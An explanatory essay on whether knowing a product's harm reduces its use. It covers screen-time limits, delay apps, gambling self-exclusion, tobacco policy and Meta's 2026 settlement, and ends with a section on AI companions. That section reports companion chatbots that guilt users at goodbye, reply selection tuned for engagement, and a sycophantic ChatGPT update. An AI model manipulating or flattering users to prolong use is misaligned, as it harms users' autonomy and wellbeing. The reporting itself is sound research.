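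TikTok judged the limit partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10% (about 11 minutes a day). TikTok told Allyn and colleagues that the complaint cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context. However, TikTok has had no need to hide a large effect, because a limit that worked would have helped its defence.

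Reminders may even increase use among people who trust the company that sends them. In 2025 the marketing researchers Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan studied how people responded to TikTok's break reminders and daily limits. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* reports that users who were less sceptical of advertising opened TikTok more often and used it for longer. They saw the app as more authentic because it had offered the tools voluntarily. More sceptical users largely ignored the reminders and did not significantly change their use.

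The university's account omits the size of the increase and whether phones logged the use or students reported it. The result also comes from one subgroup, and subgroup findings often do not replicate. Still, it suggests a problem for companies' own tools, because the people most inclined to believe a reminder may also be the ones who think better of the app after seeing it.

Reminders that users set for themselves have done somewhat better. A three-week trial randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to a control group or to Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen message when a session exceeds a limit the user has chosen. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that people with Wellspent spent less time than the control group on the apps they found most problematic. They did not become significantly more confident that they could control their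 use.

Reminders that are easy to dismiss may work only briefly. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested features already built into iPhones, which participants could easily switch off, and old patterns of use began to return after a few days. In Princeton CITP's *Our class spent 10-days self-experimenting with social media use*, students found that Apple's time limit alerted them when their time was up but did not stop them from continuing. They had more success with strategies that made the app harder to reach.

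### A delay before the app opens

An app called one sec interrupts people when they try to open other apps, such as Instagram. It prompts them to take a breath, makes them wait a few seconds, and then lets them continue or turn back. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues, who included its developer, published a six-week trial with 280 of the app's users. On average, users turned back 36% of the time. They also made 37% fewer attempts to open the other apps in the sixth week than in the first.

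This trial had no comparison group without the app, and the participants had chosen to use it. The researchers also ran an online experiment with 500 people to test which parts of the obstacle mattered. The offer to turn back had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think about their use did not.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority tested a similar idea on teenagers in *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). In the study, 269 iPhone users aged 13 to 17 installed a version of the app one sec. For the first two weeks, it only logged when they opened and closed social media apps. Each day, participants averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes on social media and typically opened an app about 50 times.

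For the next four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three prompts. On every fifth attempt to open the app, the reflection group had to say why they wanted to open it and how they felt. The planning group had to choose a time limit at every attempt, and to complete a small task if they wanted more time. The waiting group had to wait six seconds before deciding whether to open the app.

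| | Reflection | Planning | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Change in daily use from the first two weeks | −7% | −31% | −36% |
| Change in daily use compared with the reflection group | | −26% | −31% |
| Prompts at which they turned back | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| Change in number of times they opened an app | −12% | −39% | −60% |

The change in the reflection group was not statistically significant. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a later analysis of the 1.2 million interactions the phones logged, puts the reductions at 34% for planning and 38% for waiting.

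Every participant received a prompt after the first two weeks, so the experiment has no untreated group. A fall in use from the first two weeks could partly reflect something else, such as a busier month at school. The comparison with the reflection group, calculated from the authority's estimates, is more reliable because participants were assigned to groups at random. It still shows reductions of about a quarter and a third. If the reflection prompts also reduced use a little, these figures are slightly too low.

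Participants in the waiting group opened apps much less often but stayed longer each time. This suggests that the wait mostly removed quick, habitual checks, and that people who still opened an app had a reason to. Six seconds is a very short wait for something a person strongly wants. Since people turned back at 28% of prompts, many of those attempts were probably closer to reflex than to a failure to resist temptation.

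The waiting screen also told participants how often they had opened the app in the past 24 hours, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's technical appendix. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the reminder. The delay may have mattered more, since the reflection prompts had weak results, but those prompts also appeared only a fifth as often.

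The authority emphasizes that heavy users benefited most. In the waiting group, heavy users cut their time by 42% and light users by 30%. But people tend to use less after an unusually heavy fortnight anyway. The gap between heavy and light users was at least as wide in the reflection group, where heavy users cut their time by 13% and light users slightly increased theirs, so the stronger prompts may have little to do with it.

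The results for self-control are harder to explain this way because they differed between groups. Planning reduced use by 36% among teenagers with low self-control and by 25% among those with high self-control. Waiting showed the opposite pattern, reducing use by 32% in the low group and 39% in the high group. People with poor self-control may gain more from a second prompt partway through a session. When planners reached the limit they had chosen, they stopped 44% of the time, about twice as often as they turned back at the start.

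Only 8.2% of the 269 participants dropped out, and the rate was between 6% and 10% in every group. But the researchers had recruited 400 people, of whom 88 did not get the app working and another 43 were excluded because of technical errors. Those who remained were volunteers, 70% of them girls, who received a gift card worth about €54 for finishing. The authority could not check whether they had connected every social media app on their phones. The logs also did not cover tablets or computers, so some of the recorded drop in use may reflect a move to those devices.

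Use stayed lower for all four weeks, although participants turned back most often on the first day. Four weeks is too short to show whether people would learn to wait out the six seconds while thinking about something else. Satisfaction with social media, well-being and feelings of connection did not change among the 208 participants who answered the final survey. The gap between the last use at night and the first in the morning grew by about 15 minutes in the planning and waiting groups, which left more time for sleep but does not prove that anyone slept more.

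### Blocks that keep users out

A full block should reduce use more than a six-second wait, but people have stronger reasons to get around it. In May 2026 British researchers asked teenagers to try one of three restrictions for a month: a 15-minute daily limit on each app, no access between 9 pm and 7 am, or removal of the apps. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes interviews with 309 young people aged 13 to 17 and their parents.

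The 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance, and families found it impractical because it cut off conversations. More participants kept to the full removal, but that group lost the most contact with friends, and most considered it too extreme to continue. The night curfew was the easiest to enforce and the one families were most willing to keep, but it left daytime use largely unchanged, and some teenagers used their apps more before nine.

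Workarounds were common under all three restrictions. Teenagers switched to laptops and old phones, or persuaded their parents to make exceptions. The study relied on families' own reports, and some participants who disliked their assigned restriction followed a different one, so it cannot rank the restrictions by how much they reduced use. It does suggest that the strictest rule is not necessarily the most effective, because a rule works only if the household keeps enforcing it.

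Many participants disliked being the only one among their friends with a restriction and said they would more readily accept one that applied to everyone. A blocker restricts only one person's phone, so their friends can keep using the group chat without them.

People who give up social media may also fill the time with other things on the same phone. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to take a one-week break. Their symptoms of depression fell by about 25%, but their total screen time did not fall. The study had no comparison group, and people who expected a break to help were probably more likely to choose one.

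### Excluding oneself from gambling

Anyone who can install a blocker can usually find a way to remove it. National self-exclusion schemes avoid this problem by making gambling companies responsible for enforcement. GAMSTOP, a free scheme that began in Great Britain in 2018, lets people exclude themselves from online gambling for six months, one year or five years. They cannot cancel during that period, and the exclusion continues afterwards until they ask to end it. Since March 2020, every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain has had to take part.

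More than 500,000 people had registered by the end of 2024. Because the tool only restricts its users, this is strong evidence that many gamblers know they cannot rely on their own restraint. Even so, most gamblers never exclude themselves. Sweden has a similar scheme called Spelpaus. When Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff surveyed about 1,000 online gamblers there in 2020, 7% had used it.

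Of those who had self-excluded, 38% said they had gambled during their exclusion, most commonly at online casinos. The figure comes from only about 70 people, so the true share could be around 10 percentage points higher or lower. It also doesn't distinguish between a single bet and a return to daily gambling.

In GAMSTOP's own 2021 evaluation, about four in five users surveyed said they had stopped gambling or gambled less. The scheme probably caused some of that reduction, but people tend to register when their gambling is at its worst, perhaps after losing a month's wages, and many would have gambled less afterwards anyway. Users who had found a way around their exclusion may also have been less likely to answer. A randomized trial would have to refuse exclusion to some people who asked for it, which would be hard to justify.

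An American study suggests that signing up for self-exclusion may help even when enforcement fails. Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most had reduced their gambling, although half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after enrolling got in. The researchers attributed the benefit more to enrolling than to the ban. But people who were ready to enrol may have been ready to cut down anyway, so the study does not show that enrolling caused the change.

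Excluded gamblers can get around an online scheme in two main ways. They can open an account under different details, as a BBC investigation found in early 2020, or use an unlicensed site. GAMSTOP has no power over companies based abroad that operate illegally in Britain, and some websites advertise lists of casinos "not on GAMSTOP" to people searching for them. These casinos may have no deposit limits and may refuse to pay out winnings, so a gambler who moves to one may end up worse off, like the people who switched from OxyContin to heroin.

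Blocking software covers part of this gap. Programs such as Gamban and BetBlocker stop a phone or computer from opening thousands of gambling sites, including unlicensed ones, and are difficult to uninstall. They work only on devices where the gambler has installed them. Several British banks also let customers block gambling payments. Monzo, for example, makes customers wait 48 hours after asking to remove the block, which is long enough for most urges to pass. But banks recognize gambling payments by a code attached to the seller, and an unlicensed site can use the code for another kind of business.

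Each tool therefore covers a weakness in another, and someone who uses all three has to get past a gambling company's checks, blocking software and a bank block before placing a bet. Most evidence on how much blocking software and bank blocks reduce gambling is self-reported, and people who set up several barriers are probably unusually determined to stop.

### Who installs a blocker and who keeps it

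The main doubt about all these tools is that they may work only for people who already want to cut down. The table shows how both the participants and the tools differed between the social media studies.

| Tool | Who received it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok's 60-minute limit | Teenagers who had it by default | 1.4% less use |
| A 60-minute target with daily reminders | Young adults who joined a study | No significant difference from the control group |
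| Limits that users set themselves, in Allcott and colleagues' experiment | Adults recruited without mention of phone use | 16% less use |
| A six-second wait | Teenagers paid to take part | 31% less use than with reflection prompts |
| The original one sec app | People who chose to use the app | Turned back at 36% of attempts |

The bottom rows combine the stronger tools with mostly more willing people, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. Allcott and colleagues' result is the best reason to think that willingness does not explain the whole effect, because their participants had not signed up to use their phones less. But the researchers encouraged them to set limits, and naive users would have little reason to look for such a tool on their own.

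People who want to cut down also do not always keep the tool switched on. Peña--Albert, Ingram and colleagues, in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (2026), studied Detox, a Swiss-developed iPhone app that can lock people out briefly after several minutes of continuous scrolling. Of 472 people who still opened Detox every day, 53% had switched this feature off or set the threshold so high that it never triggered. The true abandonment rate is higher, because this figure excludes people who had deleted the app.

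The researchers then randomly chose 138 of these inactive users and suggested a new setting, a one-minute lock after ten minutes of scrolling. Without payment, 46% accepted. People who had said they regretted their scrolling were no more likely to accept than others. Users' earlier settings predicted acceptance better, since those who accepted had chosen shorter limits. Among users who accepted, interaction with the feature rose and then fell over the following weeks. The study measured interaction with Detox, so it does not show how much less they scrolled.

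These results suggest that many people stop using a tool without firmly deciding against it, and that asking them again is worthwhile. Brookings' *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* reports a similar proposal from Allcott and colleagues, who want platforms and phone makers to build in limits and regularly prompt people to consider them. Hoang, Cronin and Skandalis (2025) warn in *Digital Detox & the 'App-blocking App'* that a period of abstinence can renew the desire for what was blocked. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, however, people who had been paid to cut back still used the apps less after the payments ended.

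A tool that few people use will have little effect on a whole population, however well it works for them. If 5% of users, about the share who already had a limiting app before that experiment, installed a delay that cut their social media use by 31%, total use would fall by about 1.6%. TikTok's limit achieved roughly the same reduction among teenagers who had it by default. A delay switched on by default for everyone could do far more, but people who never asked for it might turn it off immediately. None of these studies tested a six-second wait on people who had not agreed to it.

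## How public awareness works through laws, prices and social norms

Public awareness of a hazard can also reduce use indirectly, through laws, prices and social norms. A warning that changes few users directly may still persuade voters and legislators, and the taxes, bans and customs that follow affect everyone, including people who never saw the warning or would never install a blocker.

This route can also fail at several steps. A government has to pass the rule, the courts have to let it stand, and the rule has to work. Smoking is the best test because many countries have completed all these steps.

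### Dividing up the fall in smoking

Brazil's smoking rate fell from 34.8% in 1989 to 18.5% in 2008. Over roughly the same period, the country raised cigarette taxes, restricted advertising and smoking in public places, put picture warnings on packs and expanded help with quitting. The policies overlapped, so the smoking rate alone does not show what effect each one had.

Levy, de Almeida and Szklo (2012), in *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model*, used a simulation to separate the effects of individual policies. The model starts with Brazil's 1989 population, divided into current, former and never smokers. In each simulated year, some people start smoking, some quit and some relapse. Simulated smoking prevalence in 2010 was 31.0% with every policy frozen at its 1989 level and 16.8% with the actual policies. The researchers then ran the model with one policy change at a time.

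| Policy change, 1989 to 2010 | Reduction in smoking by 2010 | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher prices, mostly from taxes | 27.1% | 21.2% to 32.5% |
| Limits on marketing | 7.7% | 3.9% to 11.4% |
| Smoke-free laws | 7.6% | 3.9% to 11.3% |
| Treatment for quitting | 5.5% | 1.3% to 24.8% |
| Warnings on packs | 4.4% | 2.2% to 6.5% |
| Media campaigns | 3.5% | 1.8% to 5.3% |
| All policies together | 45.9% | 27.8% to 66.4% |

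The table omits limits on sales to minors, which reduced smoking by only 0.2%. The separate reductions add up to about 56%, more than the combined 46%, because each policy can only affect people who still smoke despite the others. Price accounts for about 48% of the sum, and pack warnings and media campaigns together for about 14%.

Price matters most in the model because of the effect sizes Levy and colleagues put into it, which they took from earlier studies, mainly in rich countries, and adjusted with advice from experts. They also used judgment to set the ranges, varying the price effect by 25% in either direction, because studies of price agree fairly well, and most of the other effects by 50%. Price has a larger effect than information throughout those ranges. The lowest estimate for price is a 21% cut in smoking, while the highest estimates for warnings and campaigns total about 12%.

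The model's smoking rates for 2008 were within half a percentage point of the national survey's for both men and women. That supports its estimate of the total effect, but a model that gave taxes a smaller effect and warnings a larger one might have matched the survey equally well. The original model also underestimated the decline among people aged 18 to 24. Between 1989 and 2008, smoking in this group fell by 57% for men and 63% for women, while the model predicted 42% and 43%. Something the model leaves out, possibly a change in how their friends saw smoking, may have kept young people from starting.

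Levy, Yuan and Li (2018) estimate in *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* that American policies introduced between 1993 and 2017 reduced the use of cigarettes alone by about 35%, with taxes contributing the most. This is not independent confirmation, because the American model uses the same method and many similar assumptions.

The American simulation also starts long after most people had learned that smoking causes cancer, so its baseline trend already includes any effect of that discovery on smoking. Warner's estimate for 1975 covers the earlier period, but it combines the effect of publicity with that of the policies that accompanied it. None of these figures isolates the effect of a whole country first learning about the harm.

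### How smokers respond to price

Economists describe the response to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in smoking for each 1% rise in price. In the 2018 model, a 10% price rise reduces the number of smokers by about 4% among people under 18, 3% among those aged 18 to 24, and 1% among those aged 35 to 64. People who continue to smoke also tend to buy fewer cigarettes. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price rise reduces total consumption in rich countries by about 4%.

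The average inflation-adjusted price of a pack of cigarettes in the United States rose from $1.75 in 1993 to $6.60 in 2019, according to *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, which describes a later version of the simulation. If smokers responded in the same proportion throughout the increase, the higher price would have cut smoking by about 12% among people aged 35 to 64 and by 41% among teenagers. But the later version assumes that people aged 14 to 17 respond more strongly, with an elasticity of −0.6 instead of −0.4, which raises the teenage figure to 55%. Both elasticities are plausible, so the share of the decline attributed to price depends heavily on which one a researcher picks.

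A tax also has an advantage over a warning for people with present bias, because they pay it before they smoke. In the earlier example, someone who gives future harm 60% of its weight values an evening's scrolling at +1.6. A charge of slightly more than 1.6 that evening would stop them, while a warning would have to convince them that the next day's harm is almost 2.7 greater.

Smoke-free laws also work at the moment of use. The 2018 model assumes that a complete, well-enforced workplace ban reduces the number of smokers by 6%, and that bans in restaurants, bars and other public places add about 4% more. Strong workplace bans covered less than 2% of the country in the 1990s and about 76% by 2019.

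### Did awareness produce these policies?

If knowledge of the harm made tobacco taxes possible, the 14% attributed to warnings and campaigns leaves out most of that knowledge's influence. Smoking may have fallen because the public accepted a tax that then raised the price, and the separate contributions of public acceptance and the higher price can't be expressed as percentages. University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago* describes a study of tobacco control as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of the 1964 report.

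American tax history suggests that public awareness of a hazard is not enough to bring about higher taxes. By 1968 most Americans believed that smoking causes cancer, but the federal cigarette tax stayed at 8 cents a pack from 1951 until 1983 while inflation eroded its value. Many states did raise theirs. Congress doubled the federal tax mainly to reduce the budget deficit, so awareness may not always be necessary for a tax increase.

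The link is more convincing for smoke-free laws. Office workers have much more reason to demand a ban if they know that a colleague's smoke endangers them as well as the colleague. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. By 1990 Congress had banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights. Campaigners had been pressing for such bans before the report, so the timing does not prove that the report caused them.

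Norms may then have added to the effect of the laws. Someone who has to leave the table to smoke is reminded each time that other people mind. Among the Dutch smokers, those who felt that people around them wanted them to quit were more likely to try.

### Why people who know the harm may stay

Social pressure can also keep people using a product. Someone may know that an app is bad for them and have perfect self-control, but still use it because everyone else does.

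*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured this pressure among American college students in 2023. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money, until the researchers knew to within $20 the lowest payment the student would accept. The researchers said they would select some participants and carry out their choices, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

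Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else at their university stayed. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had offered to pay all the other participating students to leave too. Finally, they chose whether all participating students, including themselves, should leave, and they could give up money to make that happen.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
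| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if the others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Donaldson's slightly higher figures for TikTok, $59 and $28, come from an earlier version of the study.

Suppose a student's valuations of TikTok match the average, and count a campus without TikTok as zero. Using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to this student. Quitting while everyone else stays is worth $55 less, or −$79, so the student keeps using it. Now suppose a warning convinces the student that using the app does them another $20 of harm. Using it is now worth −$44, which is still better than −$79, so they still don't quit. But they would now pay $44, instead of $24, for everyone to quit. A researcher who tracked only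 the student's use would conclude that the warning had failed, although it had strengthened the student's support for a rule.

The students' explanations fit this account. Among those who would prefer a world without the app, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users said they stayed partly for fear of missing out, while 11% of Instagram users and 33% of TikTok users described an addiction.

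A pact among friends to leave might fail. When the researchers described asking the other students to leave, about seven in ten users still wanted to be paid to leave too. Each of them would have a reason to break the pact, which is an argument for an enforced rule.

The experiment has a serious weakness, because no campus ever switched off either app. The researchers had promised a shutdown only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close to testing its effects. They acknowledge that their instructions approached deception by implying that a shutdown was likely. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance at 45% on average, so most probably took the question seriously.

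Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The result is also weaker for Instagram because the median user would have wanted about $10 to accept everyone leaving. General hostility to technology companies does not seem to explain the findings, because other students who were asked about map apps wanted to keep them, whether they would lose them alone or together.

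Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Product market traps in social media* that their results strengthen the case for taxing or restricting social media. They would start with features that make life worse for people who don't use it, such as those that separate account holders from everyone else.

### Meta's settlement with the states

A coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a settlement with Meta on August 26, 2026, eight days into a federal trial. They had accused the company of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. ESG Dive reports that Meta denied the allegations.

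Meta would pay the coalition of states up to $17 billion over ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) also reports a separate agreement with Texas for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making their own payments, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

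*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the terms, which needed a court's approval. Meta would limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block their access between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent could lift either restriction. It would also hide like counts from these users, silence their notifications at night and during school hours, and offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts. An independent auditor would check that Meta complied.

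Officials' awareness contributed more to this result than teenagers' awareness did. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research, obtained through the lawsuit. Once officials learned what the company knew, they could obtain a limit for millions of teenagers who will never read those documents.

The limit resembles TikTok's 60-minute default, which cut teenagers' use by only 1.4%, but teenagers could extend TikTok's themselves with a passcode. The effect of this limit will instead depend on how many parents leave it on. Parents may face the same pressure as their children, because a parent whose child is the only one locked out at 8 pm has a reason to give in.

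The two-hour limit covers Instagram and Facebook combined but excludes messages and long-form content, according to TechSpot. Excluding messages should make the limit easier to accept, because British families rejected a 15-minute limit partly because it cut off conversations. But a teenager who spends 90 minutes on Instagram and two hours on TikTok would not reach Meta's limit. If the rival platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's limit drops to one hour and the overnight block lengthens to run from 10 pm to 7 am.

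Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that it lets Meta define harm. In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, he compares the time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. The limit leaves recommendations during those two hours largely unchanged unless teenagers or their parents choose the other feed.

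### California's law on addictive features

Two weeks later, on September 10, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709, along with a law that limits minors' chatbot sessions. Under AB 1709, companies must either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

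An earlier draft would have banned under-16s from holding accounts on any platform with an addictive feed. EPIC (2026) warned that the ban would probably not work and that courts would probably strike it down under the First Amendment. The final version lets a company keep its young users if it changes its product.

Legislators treated the failure of awareness to reduce use as a reason to act. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis of the earlier draft, notes that many young people know social media is bad for them but feel unable to quit. Newsom similarly said that parents "can't compete with the engineering". On this view, another warning would mostly tell families what they already know.

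A popular book may have helped start this wave of laws. *AB 1709* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, credits Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* with helping to prompt Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025. Platforms then closed 4.7 million accounts, and probably few of their owners had read the book. The committee did not test what caused the ban, and the number of closed accounts does not measure any drop in the time teenagers spend online.

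### When the second route goes wrong

A law based on a false warning binds even people who would have ignored the warning. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a bestseller that blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. After Senate hearings that year, American publishers adopted a strict code that ended many titles. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley used Wertham's own files to show that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

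Social media could be a similar case, since researchers still disagree about how much it harms teenagers' mental health. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that California's law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a full ban for under-16s and would cut them off from "essential information and experiences". The collective trap gives lawmakers a reason to act even without proof of psychiatric harm, because many users say they would be better off without the apps. But those users were college students, and alarming news coverage may have shaped their views.

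Warnings can also protect the companies whose products carry them. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* that the federal law on cigarette labels barred lawsuits claiming that companies' advertising after 1969 should have warned smokers more clearly. The protection was partial, because smokers could still sue for fraud. Companies can also cite awareness campaigns as an alternative to stronger rules, as NetChoice does when it proposes digital literacy lessons in place of warning labels. A court that requires the least restrictive effective measure may be persuaded unless the state can show that information has already failed.

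Restrictions can also push people to other apps or devices. In a press release quoted by ESG Dive, Meta's chief legal officer said the limits need to cover the whole industry because "teens move fluidly across dozens of apps". Meta has an interest in seeing its rivals restricted, but the British teenagers who switched to laptops and old phones suggest the concern is real. EFF fears that small platforms will close because they cannot afford to comply, and that their users will move to the largest companies.

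Evidence is mixed on whether tobacco policies move smokers to smokeless products. As cigarette smoking declined in the United States, the share of men using smokeless tobacco fell from 4.2% in 1993 to 2.8% in 2002, then rose to 3.0% by 2011. Levy and colleagues estimate that tobacco policies reduced smokeless use by 16.5% between 1993 and 2017, which would mean that the policies did not simply move smokers to another product. But they built much of this result into their model by assuming that smoke-free laws have a quarter of the effect on smokeless use that they have on cigarette use, and media campaigns half. The model also failed to predict the growth in smokeless use among young men after 2011.

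## AI companions: how they hold attention and what their users already know

A teenager who reaches a daily limit on Instagram can open another app, including an AI companion. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) distinguishes these companions from ordinary assistants by their empathetic replies, their lack of a particular task, and a design meant to support a lasting bond. Replika gives each user one companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters. Some people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions.

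Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support, and The Next Web gives Pew's figure for companionship as 4%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts social or emotional use at 27% of adults who use the internet. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that Elon's definition includes using a chatbot for amusement, so someone who only asks for comic poems could count. Within Elon's group, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of adults online.

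Use is more common among young people. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world found that 33% had an AI companion, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people with a companion have friends too. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of American teenagers in which 72% had tried a companion but only 13% used one daily.

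Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* puts average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that considers AI companions unsafe.

### How a companion comes to be optimized for engagement

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. Of the six apps that De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, three carried advertisements and five sold premium extras. Advertisers pay for attention, so longer sessions bring in more advertising revenue. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, so the company mainly needs subscribers to renew. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue that such companies sell continuity, because users must keep paying to keep the relationship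 as it is.

A company can then choose which version of the chatbot to release by giving different versions to different groups of users, measuring which group talks longer or returns more often, and keeping the version that group used. If needy replies lengthen conversations, repeated tests will select for them, even if nobody intends the chatbot to be clingy.

Chai, an AI companion company, has described doing something similar in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Robert Irvine and colleagues used records of users' behaviour to train a second model that scores possible replies by how engaging they are likely to be. The chatbot drafts several replies, and the system rejects the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The claim that most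 other companion apps select by session length is an inference from how they make money.

Companies can also train chatbots to give responses that users approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Ratings are unlikely to be the only cause of flattery, since researchers have also seen it in models before any training on human feedback, according to Public Citizen.

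Several features then give users reasons to stay or come back:

- **Memory** makes a companion more useful, but it also means that someone who leaves loses a shared history. Character.AI charges for access to better memory.
- **Praise** makes the conversation pleasant and rarely gives users a reason to end it.
- **Unprompted messages** bring back people who have drifted away. Public Citizen describes notifications to less active users in which the companion claims to be lonely and to miss them.
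- **Endless conversation** removes the stopping point that a film or novel provides, and users can start a new story whenever the old one gets dull.

The purpose of these features often has to be inferred, since a company might add memory simply because users ask for it. The intent is clearer in messages the company writes itself. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) quote the message that Character.AI showed people who tried to delete their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared".

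### What happens when users say goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

To test how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had an AI model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The widely quoted average of 37% covers these five apps. The sixth, a wellness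 app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

If people say goodbye on the five apps about as often as they do in the chat records, 4% to 9% of all conversations would include such an appeal, so the appeals are probably a small part of what keeps people on these apps.

The audit also does not show that the companies planned the replies. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies come from optimization, developers' instructions or some other part of training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters, some of which may have been written to be possessive. Chai, which had published its method for lengthening conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. The rate of clingy goodbyes is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a company optimizes for engagement.

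The researchers then tested whether the appeals work by asking 1,161 American adults to talk for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these endings and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

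| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Inclination to quit the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
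| "I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The most effective appeal kept people about 80 seconds longer. In a separate experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the appeals. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. This is a small but clear case of unwanted use, and it occurs after people decide to leave but before they do.

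Noticing the manipulation may not protect people much. Readers in the separate experiment rated all five appeals as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but the "one more thing" appeal, which had held people longest, did not make readers more inclined to quit the app.

These experiments cannot show how the appeals affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Participants had never talked to Jessie before, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. A long-term user might have learned to ignore the appeals or might find them much harder to resist.

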